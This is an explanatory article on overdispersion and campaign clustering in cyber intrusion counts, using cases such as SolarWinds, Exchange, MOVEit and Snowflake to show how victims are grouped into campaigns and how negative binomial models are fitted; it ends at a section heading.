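# Overdispersion and campaign clustering in cyber intrusion counts

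## Why intrusion counts break the Poisson assumption

Overdispersion in cyber intrusion counts is variation beyond what a model of independent events predicts. An intrusion is unauthorised access to one organisation's computer systems. Many intrusions belong to campaigns, which are sets of intrusions by one actor or cooperating group that share a route or a purpose. A campaign may reach a single bank or a great many organisations at once, as with the poisoned SolarWinds software update and the 2021 attacks on Microsoft Exchange mail servers. Victim totals therefore swing between quiet years and sudden spikes, which the Poisson process, the standard model for counting rare events, fits poorly. Insurers use these counts to price cyber policies, security contractors use them to set fees, and analysts use them to judge how often attackers will get into a given group of companies.

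An intrusion count is the number of organisations in a group that attackers got into during a set period, for example among 100 firms in one year. The count depends partly on what qualifies as an intrusion. Leslie, Harang and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Models for the Number of Successful Cyber Intrusions*, counted an intrusion only when malware had reached an organisation's machines and qualified analysts had confirmed its activity. An automatic alert was not enough, but the victim did not have to lose any data. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019) point out in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* that a breach at a common vendor can be counted as one event or as several dependent events at the vendor's clients, and they consider the second description richer. Here, each organisation counts once per campaign, however many of its machines the attackers enter, so a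 campaign that breaches ten firms adds ten to the total.

### The Poisson process and its variance

A Poisson process models events that occur independently at a given rate. *Modeling and Pricing Cyber Insurance* (Awiszus, Knispel and colleagues, 2022) defines it formally as a count that starts at zero, with independent numbers of events in non-overlapping time intervals. The number in each interval follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the rate summed over that interval. The rate may vary over time in a predetermined way, so steady growth in attacks does not violate the Poisson assumption. The assumption fails when the rate depends on chance or on past events.

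If the mean count is μ, the probability of exactly k events is

P(k) = e^(−μ) μ^k / k!

Under a Poisson model with μ = 1, a year has a 37% chance of no events, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a less than 0.4% chance of five or more.

The variance of a count is its average squared distance from the mean, and for a Poisson count it equals the mean, μ. If we divide the year into m slots so short that no two intrusions share one, each slot contains an intrusion with probability μ/m. A yes-or-no event with probability q has variance q(1 − q), so each slot has variance (μ/m)(1 − μ/m). The slots are independent under the Poisson assumption, so their variances add up to μ(1 − μ/m) for the year. As the slots shrink, m grows and this variance approaches μ.

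The Poisson derivation requires that intrusions arrive one at a time and that what happens in one time slot is independent of what happens in any other. A campaign that enters forty firms in one night breaks the first condition, and an intruder who uses passwords stolen from one firm to enter another a week later breaks the second.

Dividing the variance by the mean gives the dispersion index, which is 1 for a Poisson count and above 1 for an overdispersed one.

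### Two groups of 100 firms

Two invented groups of 100 firms, each averaging one compromised firm a year, illustrate how much clustering matters. In the first, each firm has a 1% yearly risk, independent of the others. In the second, a single campaign has a 1% chance of happening each year and compromises all 100 firms if it does.

| | Independent risks | One shared campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Mean victims per year | 1 | 1 |
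| Variance | 0.99 | 99 |
| Dispersion index | 0.99 | 99 |
| Chance of a year with no victim | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of a year with 100 victims | 10^(−200) | 1% |

For the independent firms, the variance is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.99, slightly below the Poisson value of 1 because each firm can be breached only once a year. For the shared campaign, the count is 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise zero. The mean of its square is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, and subtracting the squared mean of 1 gives a variance of 99.

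Each firm in either group has the same 1% annual risk, so studying one firm alone can't tell the groups apart. The groups differ only in how strongly intrusions at different firms are correlated. If every pair of firms has correlation ρ, the variance of the total is 0.99 × (1 + 99ρ), and the multiplier of 99 makes small correlations matter. At ρ = 0.01 the variance is 1.97, about twice the value for independent firms, although any two given firms would both suffer intrusions in the same year only about twice in 10,000 years instead of once.

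The shared-campaign group is also easy to misjudge, because an observer who follows it for ten years has a 90% chance of seeing no victims.

### What real counts look like

Published counts fall between the two extremes. Wheatley and colleagues counted 623 US hacking breaches of more than 10,000 records from 2005 to September 2017, grouped into six-month periods. The ratio of variance to mean grew from 2 to 3.5, and the Poisson model fitted significantly worse than one that allows extra variance. They measured the spread around a rising trend, so growth in hacking does not explain the extra variance. The increase from 2 to 3.5 does not necessarily mean that the clusters became tighter, however, because in their model the ratio rises automatically with the mean number of breaches.

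*Malware in the Future?* (2017), a forecasting study of the cyber events that security analysts detect, reports a much higher figure, a dispersion index of 15.29 for weekly counts over 366 weeks. The index also reflects any drift in the average over those seven years, so it probably overstates the clustering. *Forecast Relative Error Decomposition* (2024) finds a variance much larger than the mean in all four series of US data breaches it covers.

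One of those four series consists of accidental disclosures, which do not come from campaigns, so overdispersion alone does not prove that campaigns are present. Uneven reporting and differences in how careless organisations are may each explain part of the overdispersion.

### Three sources of extra variation

**Firms differ in their underlying risk.** Leslie and colleagues found that intrusion counts differed by orders of magnitude among 41 clients of one security contractor, with 149 intrusions at one organisation. Some of the difference is systematic, since larger firms are targeted more often, according to research reviewed in *A stochastic SIR model for cyber contagion* (Hillairet, Lopez and Sopgoui, 2026).

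Fixed differences in risk between firms show up when an analyst compares counts firm by firm, but they do not make the yearly totals more uneven. Suppose that half of the 100 independent firms have a yearly risk of 0.2% and half have a risk of 1.8%. The mean yearly total is still 1, and the variance is 0.98, slightly lower than the 0.99 that results when every firm has a 1% risk. For the totals to vary more than a Poisson model predicts, the risk has to rise or fall for many firms together.

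A **common shock** is one cause that can compromise several organisations at once. In October 2026 an attacker slipped credential-stealing malware into a release of LiteLLM, an open-source tool popular with AI developers. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports about 49,000 downloads of the release. This is not a count of victims, since one firm's automated systems can download the same package many times. Insurers also face common shocks from floods and storms, but they can limit those losses by selling policies in different regions. Awiszus and colleagues note that cyber risk has no such simple geographical boundary.

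**Contagion means that an intrusion at one firm makes intrusions at others more likely**, for example through stolen credentials. Journal du Net's *Supply chain attack* (2026) describes how malware hidden in packages of TanStack, a JavaScript library, infected the device of a developer at the French AI company Mistral. That device was then the starting point for poisoned versions of Mistral's own packages.

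Awiszus and colleagues call risks from a common vulnerability "systematic" and risks from contagion "systemic", terms that newcomers can easily confuse. They list supplier attacks as systemic, but a poisoned update that reaches every customer directly from one source works as a common shock. It becomes contagion only when the customers' compromised systems provide a way into other firms. One campaign can involve both, as the TanStack case did.

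Timing is the main clue for telling a common shock from contagion. Victims of a common shock tend to be hit at about the same time, while contagion spreads to further victims over time, and a yearly total hides this difference. Hillairet and colleagues trace how modellers have responded. Early work treated cyber-attacks as Poisson arrivals, later work used Hawkes processes, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of later ones, and the most recent work uses equations from epidemiology.

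### Two practical consequences

Poisson error bars on victim counts are too narrow. In the earlier example of 100 firms with one shared campaign, if the campaign happens to strike once in ten years, the record shows 100 victims. The Poisson standard error of that total is √100 = 10. Dividing both by ten years, an analyst would report 10 victims a year with a standard error of 1, but the true mean is 1 victim a year. The standard error is too small because the Poisson model treats the 100 victims as independent events, when they all came from one campaign.

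As a rule of thumb, the corrected standard error of an average is the Poisson standard error times the square root of the dispersion index. Error bars become 1.9 times as wide at an index of 3.5 and 3.9 times as wide at an index of 15.29.

Overdispersion also affects regression results. Leslie and colleagues fitted a Poisson regression, which predicts each organisation's intrusion count from its characteristics, and the leftover variation was 3.0 times what the model allows. They warn that standard errors may be unreliable in that situation. In the Poisson model, the number of computers on an organisation's network was a clear predictor of intrusions (p = 0.002). In a negative binomial model, which permits extra variance, the standard errors nearly doubled and this predictor was no longer significant (p = 0.128). The negative binomial model did not fit significantly better in a formal test,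 so this is only weak support for it, but it is still a good reason to distrust the Poisson p-value.

Shared campaigns also make it more likely that several firms are compromised together. The marginal probability is the chance that one named firm is compromised, regardless of the others. The joint probability is the chance that several named firms are all compromised in the same period. If two firms each have a 1% marginal probability of compromise in a year, multiplying gives a joint probability of 1 in 10,000, which is correct only if the risks are independent. If a single campaign compromises either both firms or neither, the joint probability is 1 in 100, which is 100 times higher. With three firms, it is 10,000 times higher than multiplication suggests.

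Multiplying probabilities as if the 100 firms in the shared-campaign group were independent makes a mass compromise look impossible. It also overstates the chance of at least one victim in a year, giving 63% when the true figure is 1%.

### Why AI developers raise the question sharply

The companies that build leading AI models depend on much of the same software. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026), the May 2026 campaign that reached Mistral also reached two OpenAI employee devices, and the attackers took a limited amount of credential material from internal code repositories. In OpenAI's view, attackers increasingly target "shared software dependencies and development tooling rather than any single company".

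Developers also share outside services. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reports that security-testing incidents at all three companies had a contractor in common. Those incidents were not break-ins at the developers, and they matter here only because a supplier that serves several developers could give an attacker a route into all of them.

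The evidence on shared attackers is weaker. The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026) identifies the group behind the TanStack campaign as TeamPCP, which also threatened to leak Mistral's internal source code. One group got into two AI developers, but it may not have picked either of them for its AI, because the campaign compromised packages from many kinds of software projects, including the automation company UiPath's. It is still plausible that groups that do want AI companies' code or models would target several of them, since the companies hold similar assets.

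The small number of firms also makes it hard to tell whether their risks are independent. Suppose five developers each have a 1% yearly risk of intrusion. If the risks are independent, all five will be compromised in the same year about once in ten billion years. If one campaign would compromise them all, it will happen about once in a hundred years. Victim counts will not soon show which figure is closer to the truth. Ten years without a victim have a 61% chance under independence and a 90% chance under complete dependence, so that record would barely favour complete dependence.

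## Sorting victims into campaigns

Every model that allows for clustering needs data in which someone has already assigned victims to campaigns. Most analysts start from a plain list of incidents and must first turn it into two linked tables. The campaign table has one row per campaign. The victim table has one row for each organisation that a campaign reached, along with that campaign's identifier. The campaign size S is the number of victim rows that share an identifier.

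| Table | Column | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | Identifier | Ties the victims together |
| Campaign | Actor, or "unknown" | Supports or undermines the grouping |
| Campaign | Route, such as a software flaw or a supplier | Shows when two campaigns share a cause |
| Campaign | Number exposed | Keeps near misses out of the victim count |
| Victim | Campaign identifier | Gives S when counted |
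| Victim | Dates of first access and of disclosure | Places the victim in a year |
| Victim | Suspected or confirmed | Allows a cautious and a generous count |
| Victim | Reason for the link | Lets someone else regroup the data later |

The analyst has to choose the group to study before filling in any rows, because S counts only victims in that group. The 2020 SolarWinds campaign had a size of 9 among US federal agencies and about 109 with companies included. In a study of 50 small law firms, its size might well be zero, in which case it would have no row. The campaign rate λ is therefore the rate of campaigns that reach at least one member of the group.

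The count also needs a defined unit, because a parent company and its subsidiaries can be treated as one organisation or several. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which draws on more than 150,000 publicly reported incidents, reports a very high incident rate among holding companies and suggests that the data may attribute subsidiaries' incidents to the parent. If a study counts parent companies, three subsidiaries of one parent compromised in the same campaign appear as one victim.

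Where investigators have established the date of first access, it is better for sorting victims than the date of disclosure. Some victims of the SolarWinds attackers lost control of their systems in 2019, but the US government learned of the campaign only in December 2020, so sorting by disclosure would put those victims in the wrong year. Late reporting also makes the most recent period look quieter than it was. Cyentia's incident count drops in the last quarter of 2024, and the institute expects the drop to disappear as reports come in.

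### Rules for linking victims

The same actor, the same route, overlapping infrastructure and the same period are each evidence that two victims belong to the same campaign, but none is enough alone.

The most natural reason to link victims is that the same actor attacked them, but one group can run many campaigns. The Winnti Group, active since at least 2012, has planted malicious code in the computer-cleaning program CCleaner and in several video games, and in 2021 it broke into Microsoft Exchange mail servers. Counting all of these attacks as one campaign would make that campaign very large and about a decade long.

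Grouping victims by a shared route of entry can merge separate campaigns or split a single one. Unrelated groups may use the same software flaw, as they did with Exchange, and one group may use several routes in a single campaign, as the SolarWinds attackers did.

Infrastructure means the servers, addresses and domains from which attackers deliver and control their malware. Shared infrastructure is much stronger evidence of a common attacker than shared malware, because a private control server normally has one operator. *Exchange servers under siege* (2021), by the Slovak security company ESET, used such evidence when malware at one victim contacted a domain the Winnti Group had used before. By contrast, ShadowPad, a tool for remote control of infected machines, was exclusive to the Winnti Group until the end of 2019, but by March 2021 ESET knew of at least five other groups with access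 to it. Tools that anyone can download are weaker evidence still.

Timing is mostly useful for separating campaigns. If an actor goes quiet for a long time and returns by a new route, it makes sense to add a new campaign row. The minimum length of the gap is arbitrary, so the analyst should choose it before seeing how it affects the counts.

The definition of a campaign gives a workable rule for grouping victims. Two victims belong together if there is evidence of a common operator, either an attribution or infrastructure that one attacker controlled, if they share a route or a purpose, and if they were attacked without a long gap in between.

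The rule should also require each victim to match the campaign as a whole, because a chain of weak links can join unrelated victims. Intruders who break into a mail server often leave a web shell, a small script that lets them control the server from a browser. In the Exchange attacks, a group called Calypso named a web shell "discover.aspx". An unidentified intruder that used ShadowPad chose the same name at one victim and "RedirSuiteServerProxy.aspx" at another. A third set of intruders used the second name on around 650 servers. ESET kept the three apart, but an analyst who linked victims by file name would merge them, adding a handful of government break-ins to a campaign of hundreds.

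### When nobody knows who did it

Attribution is often missing. Giving every unattributed victim the same campaign identifier would combine intrusions that may be unrelated into one huge campaign.

Investigators usually name a cluster after its evidence rather than its attacker. In March 2021 ESET found the same unusual loader, a program that starts other malware, at seven victims. It could not match the loader to any known group, so it called the cluster Websiic and did not name an actor. These seven victims can still be counted under one identifier, since no clustering model requires the attacker's name.

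A victim with no known link to any other is counted as a campaign of one. Some of these victims will really belong to larger campaigns that nobody has pieced together, so the table will show too many campaigns, and they will be too small. It therefore helps to keep two groupings, a strict one that accepts only firm links and a loose one that also merges victims compromised by the same route in the same weeks. If the conclusions hold under both, the missing attribution does little harm.

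Groupings also change as investigations proceed. In January 2021 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) was examining incidents in which the methods matched those of the SolarWinds attackers but the victims did not use the SolarWinds product. A dataset finalised in December 2020 would have omitted these incidents.

### SolarWinds: 18,000 or about 100?

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software monitors the networks of companies and governments. According to the US Government Accountability Office's *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), attackers breached the company as early as January 2019, and the US government later identified them as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. They tampered with the automated system that turns Orion's source code into a finished product, without changing the source code itself. SolarWinds'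 *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* describes a test run in October 2019, followed by Orion builds released between March and June 2020 that contained a back door now known as Sunburst. Customers installed these builds as routine updates.

The published SolarWinds counts shrink by a factor of several hundred from the widest to the narrowest. In its first regulatory filing, quoted in Paganini (2020), *SolarWinds confirms 18,000 customers may have been impacted*, the company reported that it had written to about 33,000 Orion customers and believed that fewer than 18,000 might have installed an affected version. In January 2021, the FBI, CISA, ODNI and NSA wrote in their *Joint Statement* (2021) that attackers had pursued "a much smaller number" of these customers, including fewer than ten government agencies. In February the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki*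 (2021) gave the figures that most people now use, 9 federal agencies and about 100 companies.

In *Modernizing the Federal Civilian Approach to Cybersecurity*, their testimony to Congress for CISA, Wales and Goldstein (2021) call organisations that received the malicious software "exposed". They call an organisation "compromised" if the attackers also opened the back door and then moved through its network. An intrusion count should include only the compromised organisations.

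SolarWinds explains that few of the 18,000 became victims because the figure counted downloads. Some customers never installed what they had downloaded, and others installed it on a server without internet access, where the back door could not contact the attackers. Records of internet name lookups suggested that only a very small proportion of the remaining servers communicated with the attackers' control server. SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 100 customers were hacked through Sunburst, and TechTarget dates that estimate to May 2021.

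Organisations whose servers ran the back door but whose networks the attackers ignored are hard to classify. Leslie and colleagues' rule of confirmed malware activity might count some of them as victims. The definition used here counts them only as exposed, because nobody used the back door to get in. Either rule can work if the analyst applies it to every campaign. Using 18,000 for SolarWinds and confirmed break-ins for the other campaigns would make SolarWinds about 165 times too large relative to the rest.

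The company's "fewer than 100" and the government's 109 count different groups. SolarWinds counted customers hacked through its own software, while the government counted victims of the whole campaign. Axios' *The long tail of the SolarWinds breach* (2021) reports an estimate by Brandon Wales, then CISA's acting director, that about 30% of the campaign's victims had no direct connection to SolarWinds. If that share applied to the later total of 109, about 76 victims would have come through Orion. SolarWinds had an interest in a low number, but the government's figures also suggest a count below 100.

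The campaign therefore gets one row with S of about 109, rather than separate rows for Orion and the remaining routes. The investigators saw one actor behind "most or all" of the compromises and one purpose, gathering intelligence. Wales and Goldstein also report related break-ins to victims' Microsoft cloud email that predate the poisoned update. Grouping strictly by route would have dropped roughly three in ten victims from the campaign.

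The figure of 109 is approximate, because it adds nine agencies to a rounded count of about 100 companies. It is also unclear whether those companies include SolarWinds itself, which the attackers entered first and which certainly belongs in the victim table. Initial reports put the number of breached organisations above 250, according to SecurityWeek, and the White House warned in February that it might find more victims.

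### Exchange: one set of flaws, many intruders

Microsoft Exchange Server is email and calendar software that organisations run on their own machines. On 2 March 2021, Microsoft issued emergency patches for four flaws in it. Attackers could use the flaws in sequence to take over any Exchange server they could reach, without a password. Web shells let them keep their access, and GAO notes that patching the flaws did not end it.

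Estimates of the damage differ even more than for SolarWinds, and none is a count of compromised organisations. GAO repeats Microsoft's figure of about 400,000 customers at risk worldwide, which measures exposure. TechSpot cites reports that one group had targeted some 30,000 organisations in the United States, but these were not necessarily compromised. ESET had detected web shells on more than 5,000 servers in over 115 countries by 10 March. It observed these directly, but only on servers that run its products, and one organisation may own several servers.

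Even a complete total would not show which victims belonged to which campaign. Exploitation began on 3 January, according to the security firm Volexity, and Microsoft first attributed it to a group it called Hafnium. ESET then identified more than ten actors who had probably used the same flaws, several of them before the patch existed.

| First seen by ESET (2021) | Group or cluster | Victims |
|---|---|---|
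| 28 February | Tick | One IT services company in East Asia |
| 1 March | LuckyMouse | One government body in the Middle East |
| 1 March | Calypso | Government bodies in the Middle East and South America, then others |
| 1 March | Websiic, actor unknown | Seven |
| 2 March, hours before the patch | Winnti Group | Two companies in East Asia |
| 3 March | Tonto Team | Two companies in Eastern Europe |
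| 3 March | ShadowPad user, actor unknown | Two companies |
| 3 March | "Opera" cluster, actor unknown | Around 650 servers |
| 4 March | Mikroceen | One utility in Central Asia |
| 5 March | DLTMiner | Several servers that others had already attacked |

The Exchange intrusions could be counted as one campaign or ten. The groups that had the exploit before the patch could not have worked it out from the patch, so they may have had a common source. But ESET could not establish how the exploit spread, and receiving the same tool does not make two groups partners. DLTMiner also had a different purpose, since it has links to a scheme for mining cryptocurrency on other people's machines, while the named groups in the table are spies. Under the linking rule above, the Exchange intrusions were separate campaigns with one shared cause. The loose grouping, which merges everyone who used the flaws,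 is worth keeping as the alternative.

Whether Exchange counts as one campaign or several also affects the victim count. ESET found several organisations that more than one group had targeted. An organisation that three groups entered is one victim row if Exchange is one campaign, and three if each group ran its own. In some cases a later group may have taken over a web shell that someone else had installed. It still gained unauthorised access, so it gets its own row if investigators can tell the two apart.

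The effect on dispersion depends mostly on the largest campaign. If campaigns arrive independently of one another, the dispersion index of the victim count is

ΣS² / ΣS

where the sums run over all campaigns. This is the average size of the campaign to which a randomly picked victim belongs. Eight rows of the table above give a usable size: 1, 1, 7, 2, 2, 2, 650 and 1. Treating servers as organisations for the sake of the example, the total is 666 victims. Merged into one campaign, they give an index of 666. Split into eight, they give

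(1 + 1 + 49 + 4 + 4 + 4 + 422,500 + 1) / 666 ≈ 634

which is hardly different, because nearly everyone is in the Opera cluster. If that cluster were really ten unrelated groups with 65 victims each, the index would drop to about 64. An analyst with limited time should therefore spend it on whether the largest cluster is really one campaign, and worry less about the small ones. For Opera the evidence is decent. The intruders gave their web shell the same name and location on every server, and on selected machines they fetched further tools from one address.

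Splitting can break the formula's assumption that campaigns arrive independently. In the Exchange case, about ten groups struck within a week because they were all using the same flaws. An analyst who enters them as ten independent campaigns gets the sizes right but understates the chance of a very bad week. The route column in the campaign table lets the analyst merge every campaign that used one flaw. The merged version is usually safer for estimating how often organisations are hit together, while the split version is better for estimating how many intruders are active or how many victims one intruder hits.

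### MOVEit and Snowflake

Two later cases bring out problems that neither SolarWinds nor Exchange raises as sharply.

In late May 2023 the extortion group Cl0p used a previously unknown flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a program for sending large files, to copy data from its users' servers. The intrusions are easy to group into one campaign because they share an actor, a flaw and a period of a few days, but they are harder to count. Internet scans at the time found roughly 2,500 to 3,000 reachable MOVEit servers, yet the security company Emsisoft's running tally passed 2,700 victim organisations. The two numbers are so close because many of those organisations had no breached server of their own. The BBC and British Airways, for instance, lost staff data through their payroll supplier, Zellis. Because the attackers entered the supplier's systems, the supplier is recorded as the victim, and the number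 of intrusions must be well below 2,700. An insurer who pays for lost data would reasonably use the larger count of organisations.

In 2024, attackers stole data from customers of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses data for other businesses. They logged in with customers' passwords, which malware had stolen from various computers over several years, and did not exploit a flaw in Snowflake's software. The accounts they entered did not require a second proof of identity. Snowflake and the security firm Mandiant notified about 165 customers that they might be exposed, and US prosecutors later charged two men over break-ins at ten or more organisations. Each victim lost its password separately, so the links between them are the actor, the target platform and the period. Without the investigators' attribution, the thefts would have looked unrelated.

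| Case | Route | Exposed | Confirmed | How sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Poisoned Orion update, plus other routes | Nearly 18,000 received the update | 9 US agencies and about 100 companies | Agencies firm, companies approximate |
| Exchange, 2021 | Four flaws in mail servers, used by more than ten groups | About 400,000 customers | More than 5,000 servers with web shells | Weak: servers, seen by one security company |
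| MOVEit, 2023 | Unknown flaw in file-transfer software | Roughly 2,500 to 3,000 servers | About 2,700 organisations lost data | Fair for lost data, poor for intrusions |
| Snowflake, 2024 | Stolen customer passwords | About 165 customers | At least 10 | A minimum, probably too low |

Only the SolarWinds row has a confirmed number that fits the definition of an intrusion without much adjustment. The ratio of confirmed to exposed is below 1 in 100 for SolarWinds and at least 1 in 17 for Snowflake, and the units do not match for the other two. This ratio varies too much to serve as a conversion factor, so it cannot turn the download figure for the poisoned LiteLLM release into a number of victims.

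### How databases hide clusters

Few analysts can research every campaign this closely, so most work from a public database, whose structure determines much of how they group victims.

Paolo Passeri founded Hackmageddon in 2011 to document significant cyber attacks from public reports, choosing them by his own judgment. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet, 2023) describes the database as having one row per attack, with the date, technique, country, target, target's industry and, where known, the attacker. An attack that affected several countries has "Multiple" in the country column, and the industry column works the same way. In the paper's data, 27.7% of attacks have "Multiple" for country and 19.87% for industry.

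The label records that an attack crossed a border or an industry line, but not how many organisations it reached, which could be one or thousands. An attack on two neighbouring firms in different countries gets the same label as a worldwide one. The database lists 10,596 attacks from 2018 to 2022, so if the 27.7% share held over those years, about 2,900 rows would carry the country label.

The two percentages cannot give the share of attacks with many victims either. A campaign against twenty French hospitals would have one country and one industry, so neither percentage would include it. A multinational company attacked at its offices in five countries might appear under "Multiple" although it is a single victim. The target column, which can also contain "multiple", would be the best guide to clusters because it refers to organisations directly.

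A database can also do the opposite and spread one campaign over many rows. Boumezoued and colleagues found 375 distinct software flaws in Hackmageddon, identified by their standard catalogue numbers. The most frequent was the 2021 flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging component, followed by flaws mostly in Exchange servers. Rows that share a flaw may be separate campaigns, as with most of the Exchange groups, or reports of the same one. The catalogue number is a useful first filter for finding rows to inspect, though most attacks in the database have none.

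A yearly row count from such a database is therefore often closer to a campaign count than to a victim count, though it matches neither exactly. Its dispersion index can thus look modest while the number of victims varies widely. To recover S, an analyst has to go back to the reports behind the "Multiple" rows, starting with the largest attacks. Where the reports give no number, a range reflects the uncertainty better than a 1.

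Databases that list victims by name give totals closer to a true victim count, but without a campaign column, readers can't tell whether eight victims were hit by one intruder or in eight unrelated intrusions.

### An invented series, counted twice

To illustrate the finished tables, suppose an analyst watches 50 firms for ten years and records the following numbers of victims.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
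|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| Campaigns | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 |

The first line counts 14 victims, nine of them in year five, which makes that year look far worse than the others. The second line counts campaigns, and years five and eight have two each. The analyst found that eight of the nine victims in year five had installed the same poisoned update and that their machines had contacted the same control server. A different intruder stole the ninth victim's password. No evidence links any of the other victims to each other, including the two in year eight.

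The campaign table, with the victims numbered V1 to V14 in order of date, is short.

| Campaign | Year | Size S | Victim rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 2 | 1 | V1 |
| C2 | 5 | 8 | V2 to V9 |
| C3 | 5 | 1 | V10 |
| C4 | 6 | 1 | V11 |
| C5 | 8 | 1 | V12 |
| C6 | 8 | 1 | V13 |
| C7 | 10 | 1 | V14 |

The 14 victim rows may represent fewer than 14 firms, because a firm hit in both year two and year eight would have two rows. The average campaign had 2 victims, but the average victim was in a campaign with (64 + 6) / 14 = 5 victims.

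That last figure is the dispersion index the grouping implies, and its accuracy depends on the link between the eight victims. If two unrelated groups had each compromised four of them, the index would fall to (16 + 16 + 6) / 14 ≈ 2.7, and with no links at all it would be 1. The yearly victim totals, and any dispersion index calculated from them alone, are the same in all three cases. The totals can therefore serve as a rough check on the grouping, though a precise check requires a formal test. If they vary much more than the campaign sizes imply, the analyst may have missed a link, or some of the campaigns may share a cause.

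## Testing for overdispersion and fitting a negative binomial

The 50 invented firms had yearly victim counts of 0, 1, 0, 0, 9, 1, 0, 2, 0 and 1. Year five looks unusually high, and a dispersion test gives the probability that a Poisson model would produce counts at least this uneven by chance. If that probability is tiny, the usual replacement is the negative binomial, which has one extra parameter, r, that sets how far the variance exceeds the mean.

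### The dispersion test

The mean is 14/10 = 1.4 victims a year. The squared distances from that mean are 1.96 for each of the five years with no victims, 0.16 for each of the three years with one, 0.36 for the year with two, and 57.76 for year five. They add up to 68.4, and dividing by 9 gives a sample variance of 7.6. The divisor is 9, not 10, because the mean comes from the same ten numbers, which leaves only nine of them free to vary. The dispersion index is 7.6/1.4 ≈ 5.4.

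The test statistic divides the sum of squared distances by the mean:

D = Σ(k − mean)² / mean = 68.4 / 1.4 ≈ 48.9

If the counts are Poisson, the variance equals the mean, so each year adds about 1 to D on average, and D averages 9. D then approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, so it exceeds 16.9 only about 5% of the time. The probability that D is 48.9 or more is about 2 in 10 million.

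That probability is too small, because the chi-squared approximation is poor when the mean count is as low as 1.4. Given 14 victims in total, the Poisson model makes each one equally likely to fall in any of the ten years, independently of the others. The exact probability that they would be spread at least this unevenly is about 1 in 100,000. The conclusion is the same here, but in a borderline case the analyst should use the exact calculation or simulate it.

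The overdispersion depends entirely on year five. The other nine years have a dispersion index of 0.95, close to the 1 expected from a Poisson process. Counting campaigns instead of victims also removes the overdispersion, and D for the yearly campaign counts is 8.7 on 9 degrees of freedom. The campaigns therefore look like independent events, and the excess variance comes from the one campaign that hit eight firms.

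We can use the same arithmetic to check the grouping of victims into campaigns. The campaign sizes implied an index of 5, so D should average 9 × 5 = 45 if the grouping is right. The observed D of 48.9 is close to that.

### A Poisson count with a rate that varies

One way to get more variance than the Poisson model allows is to let the rate itself change from year to year. Suppose that the year's rate is μg, where g is a random multiplier with an average of 1. In a year when attackers are busy, or a serious flaw is going around, g is large for all 50 firms at once. Given g, the count is Poisson:

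P(k | g) = e^(−μg) (μg)^k / k!

Nobody observes g, so the analyst has to assume a distribution for it and average over it. The usual choice is the gamma distribution, a flexible family on the positive numbers. With mean 1 and variance 1/r, its density is

f(g) = r^r g^(r−1) e^(−rg) / Γ(r)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. Multiplying the two expressions and integrating over g gives

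P(k) = [r^r μ^k / (k! Γ(r))] ∫ g^(k+r−1) e^(−(μ+r)g) dg

The integral has the same form as the gamma density and equals Γ(k+r) / (μ+r)^(k+r). After tidying up,

P(k) = [Γ(k+r) / (k! Γ(r))] × (r/(r+μ))^r × (μ/(r+μ))^k

which is the negative binomial distribution. The chance of an empty year is the middle factor, (r/(r+μ))^r.

The variance is μ + μ²/r. Poisson scatter around the year's rate contributes μ on average, and variation in the rate itself contributes μ²/r. Rodríguez points out in *Models for Count Data with Overdispersion* that this formula holds for any multiplier with mean 1 and variance 1/r. The gamma assumption only determines the exact probabilities, and people use it mainly because the integral then has a closed form. When r is very large, g hardly varies and the model is close to Poisson.

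A good negative binomial fit does not prove that the rate varies, because campaigns that arrive at a constant rate, with sizes that follow a logarithmic distribution, produce exactly the same distribution of yearly counts.

### Estimating r

The quickest method sets the formula for the variance equal to the sample variance and solves for r:

r = mean² / (variance − mean) = 1.96 / (7.6 − 1.4) ≈ 0.32

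This is the method of moments. It gives no valid estimate of r when the variance is below the mean, as it would be for the series without year five. An r of 0.32 means that the underlying rate varies greatly from year to year. Half of all years would have a rate below about 0.37 victims, and a few bad years would bring the average up to 1.4.

Maximum likelihood uses the whole shape of the data. The likelihood of a given r is the probability that the model assigns to the ten observed counts, and the estimate is the r that makes this probability largest. The best μ is simply the sample mean. For r, setting the slope of the log-likelihood to zero gives an equation that a computer solves in an instant:

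5/r + 2/(r+1) + 1/(r+2) + … + 1/(r+8) = 10 ln(1 + 1.4/r)

The 5 is the number of years with at least one victim, the 2 is the number with at least two, and the remaining terms all come from year five. The two sides are equal at r ≈ 0.44.

| Victims in a year | Observed | Poisson | Negative binomial, r = 0.32 | Negative binomial, r = 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 59% | 53% |
| 1 | 30% | 35% | 15% | 18% |
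| 2 | 10% | 24% | 8% | 10% |
| 3 to 8 | 0% | 17% | 15% | 17% |
| 9 or more | 10% | 0.002% | 3.2% | 2.4% |

The Poisson model underestimates how often both years with no victims and very bad years occur. It predicts no victims in a quarter of years, but half the years had none, and it predicts a year as bad as year five only about once in 60,000 years. The negative binomial predicts such a year every 30 or 40 years. The negative binomial fits less well in the middle of the table, where it predicts three to eight victims in about one year in six and no year fell in that range, but a shortfall of one or two years out of ten is a small discrepancy.

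Neither estimate of r is precise. The likelihood-based 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 2, which at a mean of 1.4 corresponds to a dispersion index between 1.7 and 14. A forecast that uses a single value of r leaves out most of the uncertainty.

### The likelihood-ratio test

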